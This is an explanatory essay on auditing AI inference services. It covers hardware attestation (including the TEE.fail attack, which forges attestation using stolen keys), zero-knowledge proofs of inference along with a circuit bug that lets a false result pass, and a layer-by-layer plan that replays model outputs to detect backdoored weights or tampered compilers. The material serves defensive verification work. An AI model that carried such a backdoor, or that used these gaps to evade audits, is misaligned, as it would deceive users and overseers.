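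Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in June 2024, runs AI models for Apple's devices on servers with Apple's own chips. Apple records the measurements of each production release in a public log and publishes the software images. A user's device sends requests only to servers that can attest to running software in that log. Apple therefore can't secretly give one user a different release, and outside researchers can examine the release that everyone gets. But Apple has published only part of the source, so researchers mostly examine binaries and can't apply Wheeler's double-compiling to the whole system.

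A signature can be trusted only if the signing key stays secret. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix described an attack called TEE.fail. They placed a device, built for less than $1,000, between a server's processor and its memory and recorded the encrypted traffic. From this they recovered Intel attestation keys and used them to forge evidence that software was running in a protected environment. They also used stolen keys to undermine the attestation of NVIDIA's GPUs, so that an AI model could appear protected when it wasn't. The attack requires physical access, which a cloud operator has. It did not target Apple's chips.

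Even genuine attestation only identifies software and doesn't show that it is correct. A server that loaded a malicious compiler would report that compiler's digest accurately. TorchInductor generates kernels after startup, so a measurement taken at startup covers the compiler but not those kernels. An operator can avoid this gap by compiling the model in advance and including the kernels in the measured image.

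Protected environments also help when the weights are secret. In Jin and colleagues' design, the main calculation runs at full speed on ordinary hardware, and the client later has a protected processor recalculate a random sample. If an operator has tampered with 100 of 1,000 blocks, checking 10 random blocks finds the tampering about 65 percent of the time. If only one block is bad, the chance is 1 percent. Running everything inside the protected processor would avoid sampling, but training a small vision model that way took 211 seconds, against 7 seconds normally.

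### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical proof that someone carried out a calculation correctly, which others can check without seeing its secret parts. The operator first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them. For each answer, the operator then proves that

output = circuit(weights, input)

for weights that match the commitment. The circuit is a version of the model made of additions and multiplications on whole numbers. An auditor who accepts the proof doesn't need to trust the operator's GPU, driver or machine learning compiler, because a wrong result from any of them would not satisfy the equation.

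Zero-knowledge proofs are still far too slow for ordinary use. Karvonen and colleagues cite a time of about 2,646 seconds (44 minutes) per token for ZKTorch on Llama-2-7B. For one pass of Llama-2-13B, they cite 986 seconds for zkLLM to create the commitments and 803 seconds to create the proof. (Ong and colleagues describe the 803 seconds as the time to check the proof.) Both papers multiply the zkLLM times by 2,000 tokens and get about 23 days plus 18 days for one long answer. That is probably too pessimistic, since an operator can reuse a commitment to the weights, and one pass can cover a whole answer, as in a replay. But even 803 seconds (13 minutes) per answer would limit such proofs to occasional audits.

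Someone must also translate the model into the circuit, and the program that does this is another compiler. ZKTorch, for example, is a general-purpose compiler from machine learning models to proofs. It can contain the same kinds of mistakes as XLA or TVM, and one kind is peculiar to circuits. To prove y = max(0, x), the operator supplies y, and the circuit checks three conditions:

y × (y − x) = 0,  y ≥ 0,  y ≥ x

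The equation allows only y = 0 or y = x, and the other two conditions select the larger. If the compiler leaves out y ≥ x, y = 0 passes for every x, so an operator could "prove" that max(0, 5) is 0. Honest runs would never reveal the mistake, because their answers satisfy all three conditions.

The circuit's arithmetic also differs from the GPU's. The circuit usually represents fractions as scaled whole numbers, and Ong and colleagues note that this conversion can reduce the model's quality. Yao and colleagues add that current systems can't accept a range of correctly rounded results. The operator would therefore have to serve the circuit's version of the model, or the auditor would again need a tolerance.

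### An audit of one model, layer by layer

Suppose a company serves Llama-3.1-8B on NVIDIA GPUs through TorchInductor and Triton. It answers a million requests a day, with an average answer of 500 tokens.

The auditor first has the company freeze the model and its compiled code. The company compiles the model for every batch size and prompt length it will support, and saves a digest of the weights, the captured graph, the Triton code, the PTX, the machine code and the autotuner's choices. It then turns compilation off, because otherwise an unusual request could produce new kernels after the audit.

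The auditor compares the captured graph with the model in Transformers, using a tool such as Emerge, and notes which matches rest only on random tests. Volta can check many of the matrix multiplication kernels, but the normalization kernels need another checker or extra tests. No published proof tool covers the translation from PTX to machine code. The auditor can use the saved machine code to detect later changes, but not to confirm that the original translation was correct. The auditor then runs the security evaluations on this exact build, at low and high load.

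Once the service is running, the auditor replays 1 percent of the answers on another manufacturer's hardware. That is 10,000 answers, or 5 million tokens, a day, which would cost about $15 at $3 per million tokens. If the auditor scores the tokens in batches of 5,000 and accepts a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, there will be about 10 false alarms a day. Batch averages work well for finding faults that affect many tokens, but one changed word would hardly move an average of 5,000. To find a backdoor, the auditor should therefore also examine every token with a very large gap.

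Suppose one answer contains such a token. The auditor repeats the request in eager mode on the original kind of GPU. If the strange answer persists, the weights, the serving software or the hardware may be responsible. If it disappears, compilation contributed to it, and the auditor compiles the same weights with a copy of TorchInductor and Triton built independently from reviewed source. If the strange answer does not recur with this copy, the company's copy of the compiler is the most likely cause. If it does recur, the cause may be hostile weights or a bug in the official tools, and comparing intermediate values can help distinguish them.

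| Layer | What could go wrong | Check | What remains trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hidden backdoor, or weights that exploit rounding | Digest and signature, tests on the deployed build, replay | That tests or replayed requests include the trigger |
| Graph capture | Wrong graph, or old code and weights reused | Comparison with Transformers, comparison with a fresh compilation | Rules that passed only random tests, branches that no test reached |
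| TorchInductor | Wrong fusion, or a malicious rule | Comparison of its kernels with the graph, eager replay | Python, and the code that launches kernels and manages memory |
| Triton | Wrong or malicious PTX | Build from reviewed source, kernel checkers | The reference kernels, the model of the GPU, and rounding |
| PTX | A race, or a fault outside the blocks checked | Kernel checkers on every block, tests with varied inputs | The checker and NVIDIA's description of PTX |
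| ptxas | Miscompilation or tampering | Fuzzing, replay on non-NVIDIA hardware | ptxas, for every request that nobody replays |
| Runtime and driver | Different kernels or settings from those audited | Saved kernel choices, attestation | Firmware, and the driver's own correctness |
| GPU | Faulty arithmetic, or a stolen attestation key | Replay on non-NVIDIA hardware, control of physical access | NVIDIA's design, manufacture and keys |

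NVIDIA supplies ptxas, the driver and the GPU, as well as much of the evidence about them. An auditor can rely less on NVIDIA by replaying the computation on another manufacturer's hardware, but Karvonen and colleagues tested their method only between NVIDIA GPUs. The auditor would first have to measure how much honest answers differ between the two manufacturers' hardware, and the tolerance might have to be wider.
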